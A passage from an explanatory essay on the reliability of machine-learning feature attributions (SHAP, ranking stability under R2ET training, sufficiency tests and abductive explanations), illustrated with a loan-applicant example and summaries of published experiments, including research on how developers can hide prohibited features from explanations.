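$$|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}+2\varepsilon_v.$$

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples $M$ grows. Here $n$ is the number of items scored, $\delta$ is the allowed failure rate and $B$ depends on how large the contributions can be. The second term comes from errors of up to $\varepsilon_v$ in the values that the method assigns to sets of items, and more sampling does not reduce it. If the lender's expected predictions were each off by up to half a point, a score could be off by a whole point. That would be enough to swap credit history and income, and the wrong order would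 appear in every new run.

*φ-Table* (2025) gives an example of stability without accuracy. It builds statistical tables from the features that SHAP ranks highest across a dataset. On the Bike dataset, the ranking was stable even with small samples, but the resulting table was less faithful than those for several other datasets.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even exact scores can be useless for some questions. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method. A method is complete if it has the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

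Suppose a model uses only income, and that a third of past applicants earned $20,000, a third $40,000 and a third $60,000. The model gives them risks of 30%, 15% and 15%, so the baseline, their average, is 20%. An applicant who earns $40,000 gets an income score of 15 − 20 = −5 percentage points.

She wants to know whether a $5,000 rise in income would help. One version of the model might put her risk at 12% on the higher income, and another at 18%. Both versions make the same predictions for the three incomes in the data, so her SHAP score is exactly −5 in either case. She can't tell from the score whether the rise would lower her risk or raise it. There is no sampling error here, and income ranks first because it is the only feature.

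Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist far more generally, under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and the baseline data include some values outside the range of changes she is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

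Given these assumptions, they can choose almost any behaviour near the applicant and any score, and find a model that has both. They then treat the reader as someone who must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling risk, from the scores alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be her lowest rates of correct answers, across all the models in the family, when the risk falls and when it rises respectively. Then

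$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, and no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better trade-off, even for someone who reads the full list instead of the top few.

The theorem shows that even a correctly calculated SHAP score, which measures a feature's contribution relative to the baseline, need not reveal what would happen if the feature changed. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most models. It also may not apply to a reader who knows more about the model. If the model is linear, for example, the scores reveal its behaviour. Gradients are also reliable for sufficiently small changes.

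The experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. On tabular data, LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better, perhaps because they describe the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing.

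*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for individual features can fail even with very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. A lender could try this with income and debt ratio, which overlap because income is part of the ratio. But applicants would then learn less about income alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing the model directly. If the applicant asks whether clearing her debts would lower her estimated risk, the lender can change the relevant entries and run the model once more. For a pay rise, the lender must update the debt ratio as well as the income. Testing a general claim takes many more runs. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to catch more than 90% of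 the sensitive models with no false alarms. This works only if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

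## Keeping the top features stable when the input changes slightly

A lender can calculate every score exactly and still send two nearly identical applicants different reasons. Suppose the loan applicant applies twice, and her debt ratio is slightly higher the second time. Her estimated risk stays at about 47%, but income replaces short credit history in her top three reasons. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because the scores are already exact. Under premise 4, a method that allows this change doesn't deserve her trust.

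Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to a photograph that were too small to see and left an image classifier's predicted label the same, but altered the explanation as much as possible. They found such changes for all three of the pixel-scoring methods they mainly tested. In their examples, the highlighted region moved to parts of the picture that no viewer would think relevant. They worried that such a shift could mislead a doctor who uses the highlighted region of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy.

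Their explanation starts with the shape of the model. A deep network behaves roughly like a surface made of many flat pieces. When a small change moves the input from one piece to the next, the output may hardly change, but the slope can change direction. The simplest of the three methods uses the slope, or gradient, as the score, so the scores change with it.

### Why total distance misleads

The obvious way to measure a change in an explanation is to square the change in each score, add up the squares and take the root. This can give the wrong answer for someone who reads only the top three. Here are the sizes of the four largest scores in the loan table, with two possible changes:

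| | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Credit history | Income | Distance moved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 14 | 11 | 6 | 5 | |
| Change A | 18 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Change B | 14 | 11 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.85 |

Change A moves the scores more than five times as far as Change B but keeps the same top three features, while Change B puts income in third place. Chen and colleagues illustrate the same problem with images. One explanation moved 0.10 from the original and kept 92% of the top 50 pixels, while another moved only 0.07 and kept 36%.

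Some newer tools still measure change across all features. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) turns the scores into shares of their total and measures how far the shares diverge. For the four scores above, its formula gives both changes ratings above 0.998 out of 1, with change B rated slightly better.

The usual alternative is Precision@k, the fraction of the original top-k features that are still in the top k afterwards. Change A scores 100% and change B scores 67%. But Precision@k ignores the order within the top k, and it penalizes a swap between features with nearly equal scores as much as any other. More importantly, it is a good measure of whether the lender would print the same reasons, but not of whether the model is treating the applicant in the same way. If the other six scores stayed the same, change A would raise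 her estimated risk to 54% and she would lose the loan.

### Ranking thickness

Chen and colleagues, who justify their focus on the top features by the limits of human cognition, measure stability by what they call ranking thickness. It starts from the gap between two features' scores. If $I_i(x)$ is the score of feature $i$ for input $x$, the gap is

$$h(x,i,j)=I_i(x)-I_j(x).$$

Credit history leads income by 1 point in the loan table, and it stays ahead for any nearby applicant whose gap is still positive. An early definition of thickness is the share of nearby inputs for which the order holds:

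$$\tilde\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x(t),i,j)\ge 0\bigr]\,dt\right],\qquad x(t)=(1-t)x+tx'.$$

To calculate thickness, one picks a nearby input $x'$, moves towards it in a straight line, and records the fraction of the line on which feature $i$ still ranks above the other feature. The thickness is the average of this fraction over many choices of $x'$. If credit history ranks above income along the whole line to three nearby applicants and half of the line to a fourth, its thickness against income is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

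This share is hard to use in training. At each point on the line the answer is yes or no, so a small adjustment to the model usually changes nothing, and the training program can't tell which adjustments help. Chen and colleagues therefore use a relaxed version that averages the gap itself:

$$\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h(x(t),i,j)\,dt\right].$$

The relaxed version can favour the less stable pair. Suppose one pair has a gap of +4 on three quarters of the nearby inputs and −2 on the rest. Its average gap is 2.5, even though its order reverses on a quarter of those inputs. A pair with a constant gap of +1 never changes order, but its average is only 1.

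To cover the whole list, Chen and colleagues average the thickness over every pair of one top-k feature and one remaining feature:

$$\Theta_k=\frac{1}{k(n-k)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\Theta_{ij}.$$

Three top features out of ten form 21 pairs with the seven others. For this applicant, the gaps in those pairs average about 7.5 points, but third and fourth place are only 1 point apart. Adding 3 points to missed payments would raise the average gap by 1 point without widening the gap between third and fourth place. One variant of the method concentrates on the features nearest that boundary, which seems a better fit for a letter that gives three reasons.

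### What keeps the order in place

Calculating thickness directly means testing many nearby inputs. Chen and colleagues avoid this with bounds that hold for changes of size up to $\epsilon$:

$$h(x,i,j)-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert H_i(x)-H_j(x)\rVert\;\le\;\Theta_{ij}\;\le\;h(x,i,j)+\epsilon(L_i+L_j).$$

Here $H_i(x)$ lists how fast feature $i$'s score changes as each input changes, and $L_i$ is the largest size of $H_i$ near $x$. When the scores are gradients, the entries of $H_i$ are second derivatives of the model.

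Suppose the gap is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and the two lists of rates differ by 2. In the worst direction, the gap shrinks steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, which is the lower bound. If the rates differed by 4, the features would swap places halfway. The order is therefore safest when the gap is wide and the scores change slowly. The proof of the lower bound assumes constant rates along the line, so the bound is an approximation for small changes, not a strict guarantee.

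Their training method, R2ET, acts on both quantities. It looks for the model parameters $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x,i,j)+\lambda_2\lVert H(x)\rVert\right].$$

- $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions.
- The double sum rewards wide gaps between the top-k features and the rest. With three top features out of ten, it counts each top score seven times and subtracts each of the others three times.
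- The last term penalises large second derivatives, so that scores change slowly from one input to the next.

The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each goal matters. Setting $\lambda_1$ to zero gives an older method that only smooths the model, and setting $\lambda_2$ to zero gives a version that only widens the gaps.

R2ET changes the model, not the explanation method. Each training step is designed to preserve the feature ranking from the previous step, without independent information about which features belong at the top.

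### How well it works

Chen and colleagues presented the latest and fullest version of this work at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. They attacked each trained model in two ways without changing the predicted class. In the distance-based attack, they moved the scores as far as possible. In the ranking-based attack, they tried to push the top-k features below the others. The table gives Precision@k in percent for seven of their eight datasets. Softplus is a simpler defence that replaces the sharp corners in a network with smooth curves.

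| Data | Features | Ordinary training, distance attack | Ordinary training, ranking attack | Softplus, ranking attack | R2ET, gaps only, ranking attack | R2ET, ranking attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult (income) | 28 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank (marketing) | 18 | 94.0 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 16 | 99.7 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
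| Colour photographs | 1,024 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Brain networks (ADHD) | 6,555 | 81.1 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| Brain networks (BP) | 3,240 | 88.9 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

The choice of attack mattered greatly for the ADHD networks, where an ordinary model kept 81% of its top features under one attack and less than half under the other. It made almost no difference for Adult. The paper states that more than half of the models kept at least 90% of their top features under distance-based attacks, but only 31 of its 78 published results reach that level. The eighth dataset consists of medical images, and for these the researchers ranked units inside the network instead of pixels. The distance-based attack did more damage there to every model except the ordinary one. Developers should therefore test with both kinds of attack.

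R2ET helped most with the digits and the ADHD networks. Softplus did better than the full method on all three tables of personal data, which most resemble a loan application, and on one of them, Bank, the full method did worse than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues recommend the gaps-only version for data with few features.

They also report that thickness predicts how hard an explanation is to attack. For R2ET on COMPAS, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps an attacker needed to displace a top feature, compared with 0.06 for the size of the second derivatives. But the 0.89 came from measuring thickness on inputs altered by an attack. When they used random nearby inputs instead, the correlation fell to 0.31.

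The benefit doesn't always carry over to another explanation method either. Chen and colleagues trained with gradients and then explained some of the same models with Integrated Gradients. On the Adult dataset, Precision@k under a ranking-based attack was 71.8% for the ordinary model and 54.0% for R2ET. They did not test SHAP, so a lender that uses it can't assume R2ET would stabilise its letters.

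### The link to human limits

If people can use only a few features, the results for short lists matter most, but the main experiments used lists of 8 to 100 features. Eight is half the number of features in COMPAS, so two random lists of eight would share half their entries on average.

Chen and colleagues also tested shorter lists, and the results favour Softplus, the simpler defence. With $k=2$, Softplus kept 100% of the top features on all three tabular datasets. R2ET matched it on Adult and Bank but kept only 79.4% on COMPAS. With $k=5$, Softplus kept at least 99.4% and R2ET kept between 88.8% and 93.2%. On the digits, R2ET kept 81.4% at $k=10$ and Softplus kept 54.9%, but a reader would learn very little about a digit from ten pixels.

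The paper's conference checklist confirms that the experiments involved no readers, so they can't show whether people notice when the top features change, or trust a model more when the features stay the same. A loan applicant usually gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. An officer who handles many similar applicants is more likely to notice, and a study could test this by showing officers pairs of nearly identical cases, some with matching reasons and some with different ones. Chao Chen has since continued the technical side of the research with a largely different team in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

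The attacks are also a poor guide to what ordinary applicants would experience. The attacker knows the model's parameters and searches for the most damaging change. Some features in the tables come from text entries that the researchers converted into yes-or-no values, and an attack that moves in small steps can leave such a feature with a value between yes and no, which no real applicant would have. A lender worried about consistency could learn more by making realistic changes, such as adding one missed payment or rounding the income, and counting how often the top three features change.

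### When the explanation ought to change

An unstable explanation can accurately describe a model that relies on different features for similar inputs. Suppose a model gives risk points for missed payments and for debt ratio, but counts only the larger of the two. One applicant gets 10.1 points for missed payments and 10.0 for debt ratio, while another gets 10.0 and 10.1, so the model's output is 10.1 for both. A gradient method gives the first applicant's debt ratio a score of zero, because changing it slightly would not affect the output. For the second applicant, missed payments get a score of zero for the same reason. Both explanations are correct, even though the top feature changes and the output does not.

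SHAP scores would change much less. If an unknown feature contributes nothing, the first applicant's scores are 5.1 for missed payments and 5.0 for debt ratio, and the second applicant's are 5.0 and 5.1. The top feature still changes, but anyone who saw the scores would know the two features were nearly equal.

Some instability is unavoidable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that no explanation that follows the model's local behaviour can be stable where a tiny change in the input makes the output jump. The proof has to exclude explanations that never change, such as the same three reasons sent to every loan applicant, because they are perfectly stable whatever the model does.

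*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It argues that robust explanations should help to uncover what drives a model, since without robustness several conflicting explanations can exist for the same behaviour. This is reasonable where the model's output changes smoothly with its input. If two applicants are almost the same and the model responds to them in almost the same way, a large difference between their explanations probably comes from the method. But stable explanations can't establish that the model responds smoothly, so one has to examine the model to find out.

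Stability has another use that doesn't depend on anyone's attention span. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient becomes informative about the model's behaviour nearby if the reader also knows how quickly the gradient can change. Suppose the applicant's estimated risk falls by 0.4 points per $1,000 of extra income, and this rate changes by at most 0.05 for each further $1,000. A $5,000 rise must then lower her risk by at least

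$$5\times0.4-\tfrac12\times0.05\times5^2\approx1.4\text{ points}.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a SHAP score alone isn't enough to answer this kind of question. The lender would have to know the limit on the rate and print it in the letter, because stability doesn't help the applicant unless she is told about it.

### What training for stability can hide

Smoothing an explanation without changing the model can make it more stable, and so can training the model to be robust, but either method can conceal something. In the example where only the larger count matters, averaging the gradients over nearby applicants would give missed payments and debt ratio roughly equal scores for both people. Each person would conclude that a small improvement in either would help, when only an improvement in the larger one would. *φ-Table* warns that smoothing and robust training can both make explanations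 less sensitive without necessarily keeping them faithful.

R2ET instead changes the model, so the gradient remains an exact description of the model that the lender uses. The risk is that the model may lose accurate patterns, because large second derivatives can reflect real thresholds and interactions. If missed payments are a worse sign for borrowers who already have heavy debts, a penalty on second derivatives tends to weaken that interaction in the model. Rewarding wide gaps also tends to make the model more sensitive to the features already at the top and less sensitive to the others. The loan model could become less sensitive to income, which ranks fourth and was the reason for this applicant's approval.

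The published results show some signs that making the top features more stable reduces predictive performance. Chen and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one comparison on the ADHD networks, where R2ET improved stability most, AUC fell from 0.766 with ordinary training to 0.717. Chen and colleagues say they report models for this dataset only if their AUC is at least 0.74, so one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different selection. The loss was smaller elsewhere. On the digits, versions of R2ET lost less than 2% of AUC and improved Precision@k by 20 to 40 points.

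The researchers also checked faithfulness on six datasets. On all six, removing the top features changed R2ET's predictions more than the ordinary model's, which suggests that the listed features mattered. On three, however, changing the predicted class required removing a larger fraction of the features for R2ET than for the ordinary model. These tests compare each explanation with the model it describes, so they can't show whether R2ET has removed a useful threshold from the model. The explanation would still be faithful to the new model without that threshold.

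*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) addresses this tension by accepting an explanation only where a lower bound on its faithfulness is above one limit and an upper bound on its instability is below another. The lender that sent everyone the same three reasons would meet the instability limit but fail the faithfulness limit. A lender whose model has a real threshold might fail the instability limit for applicants near that threshold. It would do better to tell those applicants that they are near a threshold than to retrain the model until its explanations passed.

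## Whether a short explanation says enough

Even if the top three scores in the loan table were exact and never changed, a letter that printed only those three would mislead the applicant. They give a risk of 51%, which is over the 50% limit and points to a refusal, but the lender approved her loan. Printing one more row doesn't always help. The top two rows give 45%, which correctly points to approval. Adding the third row raises the risk to 51%, and adding income brings it back below the limit.

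The three-row list lacks sufficiency, the degree to which the listed features alone determine the model's output. Adding up the printed scores is only a rough way to judge this. In the earlier SHAP example with two features, missed payments had a score of 14, which suggests a risk of 34%. But the expected risk for someone known only to have missed those payments was 30%. The two figures differ because the score included a share of the interaction with debt ratio. To measure sufficiency, someone has to run the model with the other features missing.

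### Keeping the listed features or removing them

Researchers often do this with a pair of tests. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for a case, $f(x_S)$ its output when the tester keeps only the listed features $S$, and $f(x_{\setminus S})$ its output when the tester removes them and keeps the rest. Then

$$\text{sufficiency gap}=f(x)-f(x_S),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S}).$$

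A gap near zero means the listed features almost reproduce the output by themselves. High comprehensiveness means the output changes a lot when they are removed.

Suppose the loan model has no interactions, and the tester fills in missing features with values from past applicants and averages the results. Keeping only the top three features gives 51%, so the sufficiency gap is −4 points. Removing those three instead gives 16%, so comprehensiveness is 31 points. The top three look like a good explanation by these measures because 4 points is small compared with 31. But keeping only those three leads to the wrong decision, so a tester should also check which side of the limit the output falls on.

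The tests for sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree. The model from the discussion of stability counts only the larger of two risk scores, so it outputs 10.1 for an applicant with 10.1 points for missed payments and 10.0 for debt ratio. Missed payments alone reproduce that output, so they are perfectly sufficient. But removing them lowers the output only to 10.0, the debt ratio score, so they would seem hardly to matter if judged by comprehensiveness alone.

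The main weakness of both tests is that the altered inputs may be unrealistic. If the tester keeps the applicant's short credit history and fills in the age of her newest account at random, that account may be older than her whole credit history. The training data included no such person, so the model's output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the missing information. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that the software for Anchor, a popular method that looks for short if-then rules, can also generate samples that don't belong to the distribution of the data.

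The tester could instead draw replacements only from applicants who resemble this one on the features she keeps. People with short credit histories mostly have new accounts, so the altered cases would be realistic. But the test would then treat information about accounts as part of the list, even though the list doesn't contain it.

### Sets of features that guarantee the decision

Logic-based methods replace the average with a guarantee. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values fix the model's decision whatever values the other features take, and from which nobody can drop a feature without losing that guarantee. For a model $\kappa$ that gives case $v$ the decision $c$, the guarantee for a set $S$ is

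$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \text{if } x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in S,\ \text{then } \kappa(x)=c.$$

A program can find such a set by starting with all the features and checking them one at a time, removing each one if the remaining features still guarantee the same decision.

Marques-Silva criticises the most popular explanation methods for lacking this guarantee, and mentions an explanation that was consistent with both an approved and a declined bank loan. The applicant's top three features are also consistent with either decision. Someone with the same missed payments, debt ratio and credit history, but whose other features had no net effect, would have an estimated risk of 51%. The lender would refuse that person and approve this applicant, but could give both the same three reasons.

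The guarantee is easy to calculate for a smaller model. Suppose a lender checks five yes-or-no conditions and approves anyone who meets at least three. One applicant meets all five. The table shows how likely approval is for another applicant who also meets the listed conditions, if that applicant is equally likely to meet or miss each of the others.

| Conditions listed | Still needed for approval | Chance of approval |
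|---:|---|---:|
| 3 | Nothing | 100% |
| 2 | At least one of the other three | 87.5% |
| 1 | At least two of the other four | 68.75% |
| 0 | At least three of the five | 50% |

With two conditions listed, the person is denied approval only if they meet none of the other three, which has a probability of 1/8. With one listed, they are denied in 5 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four.

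Any three of the five conditions form an abductive explanation, so there are ten equally correct explanations. SHAP would score each condition at 10 points, which gives no reason to stop at three. An abductive explanation does give a reason to stop, but a reader who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the other two conditions played no part.

### Accepting a small chance of error

Abductive explanations can be long because they have to cover every combination of values, however rare. The probabilistic version allows some exceptions. It requires the decision to hold with a probability of at least $\delta$ when the listed features keep their values:

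$$\Pr\bigl(\kappa(x)=c \mid x_S=v_S\bigr)\ge\delta.$$

In the example, two conditions are enough if $\delta$ is 0.85, but a $\delta$ of 0.9 requires three.

The probability depends on assumptions about the unlisted features. If only one applicant in five meets each unlisted condition, an applicant who meets the two listed conditions is approved with a probability of $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%, instead of 87.5%. The three-condition guarantee holds under either assumption. A lender that prints "these two facts settle 87.5% of cases" therefore has to say which cases it means.

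Adding a true fact can also lower the probability. Suppose another applicant meets the first three conditions and misses the last two. Given only that she met the first two, the probability of approval is 87.5%. Adding that she missed the fourth lowers it to 75%, because approval then requires at least one of the two remaining conditions. The third row of the loan table had a similar effect. A program that searches for short explanations by dropping one feature at a time may therefore stop at a set even though a smaller set within it would pass.

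### How short the lists can be

Izza and colleagues wanted explanations short enough for human decision-makers. They cited Miller's seven plus or minus two, although that figure came from quite different tasks, and set target sizes of nine, seven and four features. They tested these targets on naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each feature separately. When an abductive explanation was longer than the target, their program dropped features as long as the probability stayed at or above $\delta$.

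These results, with $\delta$ at 0.95, are for three of their ten datasets, which cover people's incomes (Adult), whether mushrooms are poisonous (Agaricus) and politicians' voting records (Vote). Each cell gives the average number of features and, in brackets, the average probability that those features fix the decision.

| Data | Full guarantee | Target 9 | Target 7 | Target 4 | Cases that met target 4 |
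|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult | 6.8 | 6.8 (99.99%) | 5.9 (98.9%) | 3.9 (96.9%) | 80% |
| Agaricus | 10.3 | 6.9 (97.6%) | 5.3 (96.6%) | 4.8 (96.2%) | 55% |
| Vote | 5.3 | 5.3 (100%) | 5.3 (99.9%) | 4.1 (98.3%) | 64% |

Allowing a few exceptions roughly halved the length of the mushroom explanations, but four features were often too few. The paper states that average sizes were always below the target, but the last two averages for the four-feature target are above it. With a stricter $\delta$ of 0.98, only 29% of the mushroom explanations got down to four features.

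Explanations of some models can be shortened much less. Izza and colleagues also studied decision diagrams, which lead from one question about a feature to the next. For a lending dataset with nine features, the smallest explanation with a full guarantee averaged 8.0 features, and lowering $\delta$ to 0.9 reduced that only to 7.2. For a decision tree that detected spam, the same change cut the average from 7.4 features to 2.4. The number of features needed to settle a decision depends on the model and the case, regardless of how many a reader can take in.

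All these probabilities are calculated as if features were independent and every value were equally likely, so the loan applicant with an account older than her credit history would count as much as any real customer. This assumption also affects comparisons. Anchor's rules for the Adult decision tree had an average probability of 76.8% when Anchor drew its samples from the real data, and 93.7% when Izza and colleagues gave it uniform samples to match their scoring. Some of Anchor's poor performance in the original comparison therefore came from scoring it on a population it wasn't built for, but on other datasets it still did badly with uniform samples.

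These experiments show that programs can often produce short lists that nearly determine the decision. No readers took part, so the experiments didn't test whether people understand the lists better.

The features that are enough to guarantee a model's decision can also differ from those with the highest scores. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a logic-based tool, on security alerts from three mobile-network datasets with up to 478 features. The tools selected significantly different features, and VoTE-XAI's lists were shorter and varied less between alerts for the same type of attack. But VoTE-XAI missed none of SHAP's top-ranked features. In these data, SHAP's top-ranked features seem to have been a good start on a sufficient list, but not enough on their own.

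### Close decisions need longer lists

How many features a guarantee needs also depends on how close the decision was. Suppose again that the loan model has no interactions. The applicant's risk is 47% and the limit is 50%, so the lender can leave features off the list only if their worst possible values would together add no more than 3 points. If $\Delta_i$ is the most that changing feature $i$ could raise her risk, the condition is

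$$\sum_{i\notin S}\Delta_i\le 3 .$$

Suppose the number of accounts could add at most 1 point, the age of her newest account at most 2, and every other feature more than that. The lender could leave out those two features but would have to list the other eight. An applicant with an estimated risk of 10% has 40 points to spare, so a much shorter list might guarantee approval. A fixed limit of three reasons will therefore serve people near the cut-off worst, and they may have the most cause to ask for an explanation.

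Finding the shortest list is easy here, because the program can leave out the features with the smallest $\Delta_i$ until it has used up the margin. Interactions between features make it much harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies neural additive models, which use a separate small neural network for each feature and add up the results. Earlier work had shown that for these models the number of checks needed to find a smallest guaranteed set grows only in proportion to the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues proved that if some of the small networks combine even a limited number of features, finding such a set becomes as hard, in the worst case, as it is for neural networks in general.

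When interactions link features only within small, separate groups, a program can still find the shortest list by treating each group as a single unit. Otherwise, it can apply a stricter test, in which a feature that appears in two interactions may take a different worst-case value in each. For example, the test could give the same applicant two different incomes at once. Because this is impossible for a real applicant, the test overestimates the risk that unlisted features could change the decision. It may therefore require a longer list than necessary, but any list that passes is still sufficient.

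The usual alternative is to drop features one at a time, which can leave a list that is longer than necessary. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income, and also anyone with both good savings and a long employment record. If an applicant has all three and a program drops income first, it then has to keep both savings and employment, although income alone would have been enough.

In experiments on nine datasets, Refaeli and colleagues found much shorter lists of features for some credit models. When the interactions formed small groups, explanations on German Credit used an average of 31.3% of the original 20 features (about 6), compared with 66.3% (about 13) for the basic one-at-a-time method and 54.8% (about 11) for a version that chose the order more carefully. On HELOC, a home-equity loan dataset, the new method used 21.1% and the alternatives used 55.2% and 62.3%. The stricter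 test had mixed results. On COMPAS, its lists included 50.6% of the features, more than either alternative (50.3% and 39.9%).

In the main experiments, these guarantees covered only inputs within a small distance of the original case, so they would cover a slight change in an unlisted income but not a doubling. On a breast-cancer dataset, the shortest lists contained an average of 1.6% of the features, or less than one feature per patient. So for many patients, an empty list was sufficient because no small change could alter the prediction. An empty list is useful evidence of the model's stability, but it doesn't explain a patient's result.

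### Leaving out a feature on purpose

A developer can also use a short explanation to hide something. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that left both out. The explanation, a set of if-then rules describing the whole model, instead used features that readers would expect, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation than if they saw the model itself.

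Lakkaraju and Bastani had written the model itself as readable rules, like its explanations, so the experts could judge it directly. People who knew how the model worked distrusted it, which showed that the extra trust was a mistake. Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, which supports premise 3 more strongly than most experiments do. Readers judged the model by the listed features, and the choice of features misled them.

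Their method exploits the usual measure of fidelity, which is how often an explanation's predictions match the model's. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from a particular ethnic group, all of whom live in one district where nobody else lives. The rule "refuse applicants from that district" then matches every decision without mentioning ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity in this sense and still be misleading. The same risk arises when other features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited one.

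Testing sufficiency on realistic applicants would not expose such a lender, because district does predict every decision. To expose it, an auditor would have to change an applicant's ethnicity while keeping her district the same. No applicant in this example has that combination, so the auditor would need the kind of unrealistic input that makes sufficiency tests unreliable.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can also exploit the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP use. Both methods run a model on altered copies of a case, which often look different from real cases. A developer can train a detector to recognise the copies, then build a model that uses a prohibited feature to discriminate against real applicants but switches to harmless features whenever the detector finds a copy. The explanation can then hide the prohibited feature even though the software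 works as designed.

Even an explanation that logically guarantees the decision can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose one of the five conditions in the earlier example is being a citizen, and the law forbids the lender to use it. Of the ten sets of three conditions that guarantee approval, six include citizenship and four don't. The lender could always print one of those four, and every letter would be correct. To catch this, an auditor has to check whether citizenship appears in any of the possible explanations. Izza and colleagues mention research on this problem, which is hard for models in general, though programs can solve it efficiently for some types of model.

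### What the reader needs to do

An auditor looking for a forbidden feature needs different information from a person who wants to predict the model's output. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) draw a similar contrast for loan decisions in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. A rejected applicant deciding what to change may want only the main factors, while a compliance officer checking for illegal discrimination may want every detail, because even a small effect of gender is a breach.

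They tested this with invented stories about medical treatment for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 287 people online and analysed responses from the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant saw one kind of explanation, a list of weights for the alien's traits, presented as advice from an "alien researcher". The weights were as faithful as possible, sparse (with many set to zero), robust (the same for similar aliens), or both sparse and robust. Participants practised on 10 cases with the right answers given, then judged 30 more.

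In one task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. People with the most faithful explanations did reliably better than each of the other three groups. The trait often had a weight of only about 0.05 in the doctor's decisions, which a sparse explanation could reduce to zero. One participant who saw sparse explanations noticed that the trait had a weight of zero even in practice cases where the doctor had broken the rule. A bank auditor has no known answers to compare with the explanations, so she would probably miss the omission.

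Even with faithful weights, four participants checked whether the forbidden trait had the smallest weight, when they should have checked whether it had any weight at all. Anyone who gives an auditor the complete loan table should therefore also explain that a tiny score can matter.

In another task, participants predicted whether an alien was healthy, which required multiplying each trait by its weight and adding the results. Nofshin and colleagues expected sparse explanations to work best under time pressure because they leave less to calculate. They based this on a simulation in which hurried readers used only the two largest weights. Among all participants, however, time pressure produced no significant difference between the four kinds of explanation.

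Among the better-scoring half of participants, those given sparse explanations scored higher than those given the most faithful ones. This is weak evidence, because each group usually had only about ten people and the researchers selected the better half using the same scores they then compared. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure could explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of short explanations, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

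In another task, participants judged whether a change in one measurement had raised or lowered an alien's risk. They did best with explanations that stayed the same for similar aliens, although when all participants were counted, the lead was reliable only over sparse explanations. The explanations that stayed the same described the general trend and ignored the local detail that someone would need to find a slight use of a forbidden trait.

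A lender that wants to satisfy both the applicant and the auditor should give them explanations of different lengths. The applicant's letter can be short if it includes income and the combined effect of the factors it leaves out. The auditor needs a complete list and access to the model, because even a complete list with a zero beside ethnicity could describe a model that uses the applicant's district as a proxy.

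## Rules and displays made for readers with limited attention

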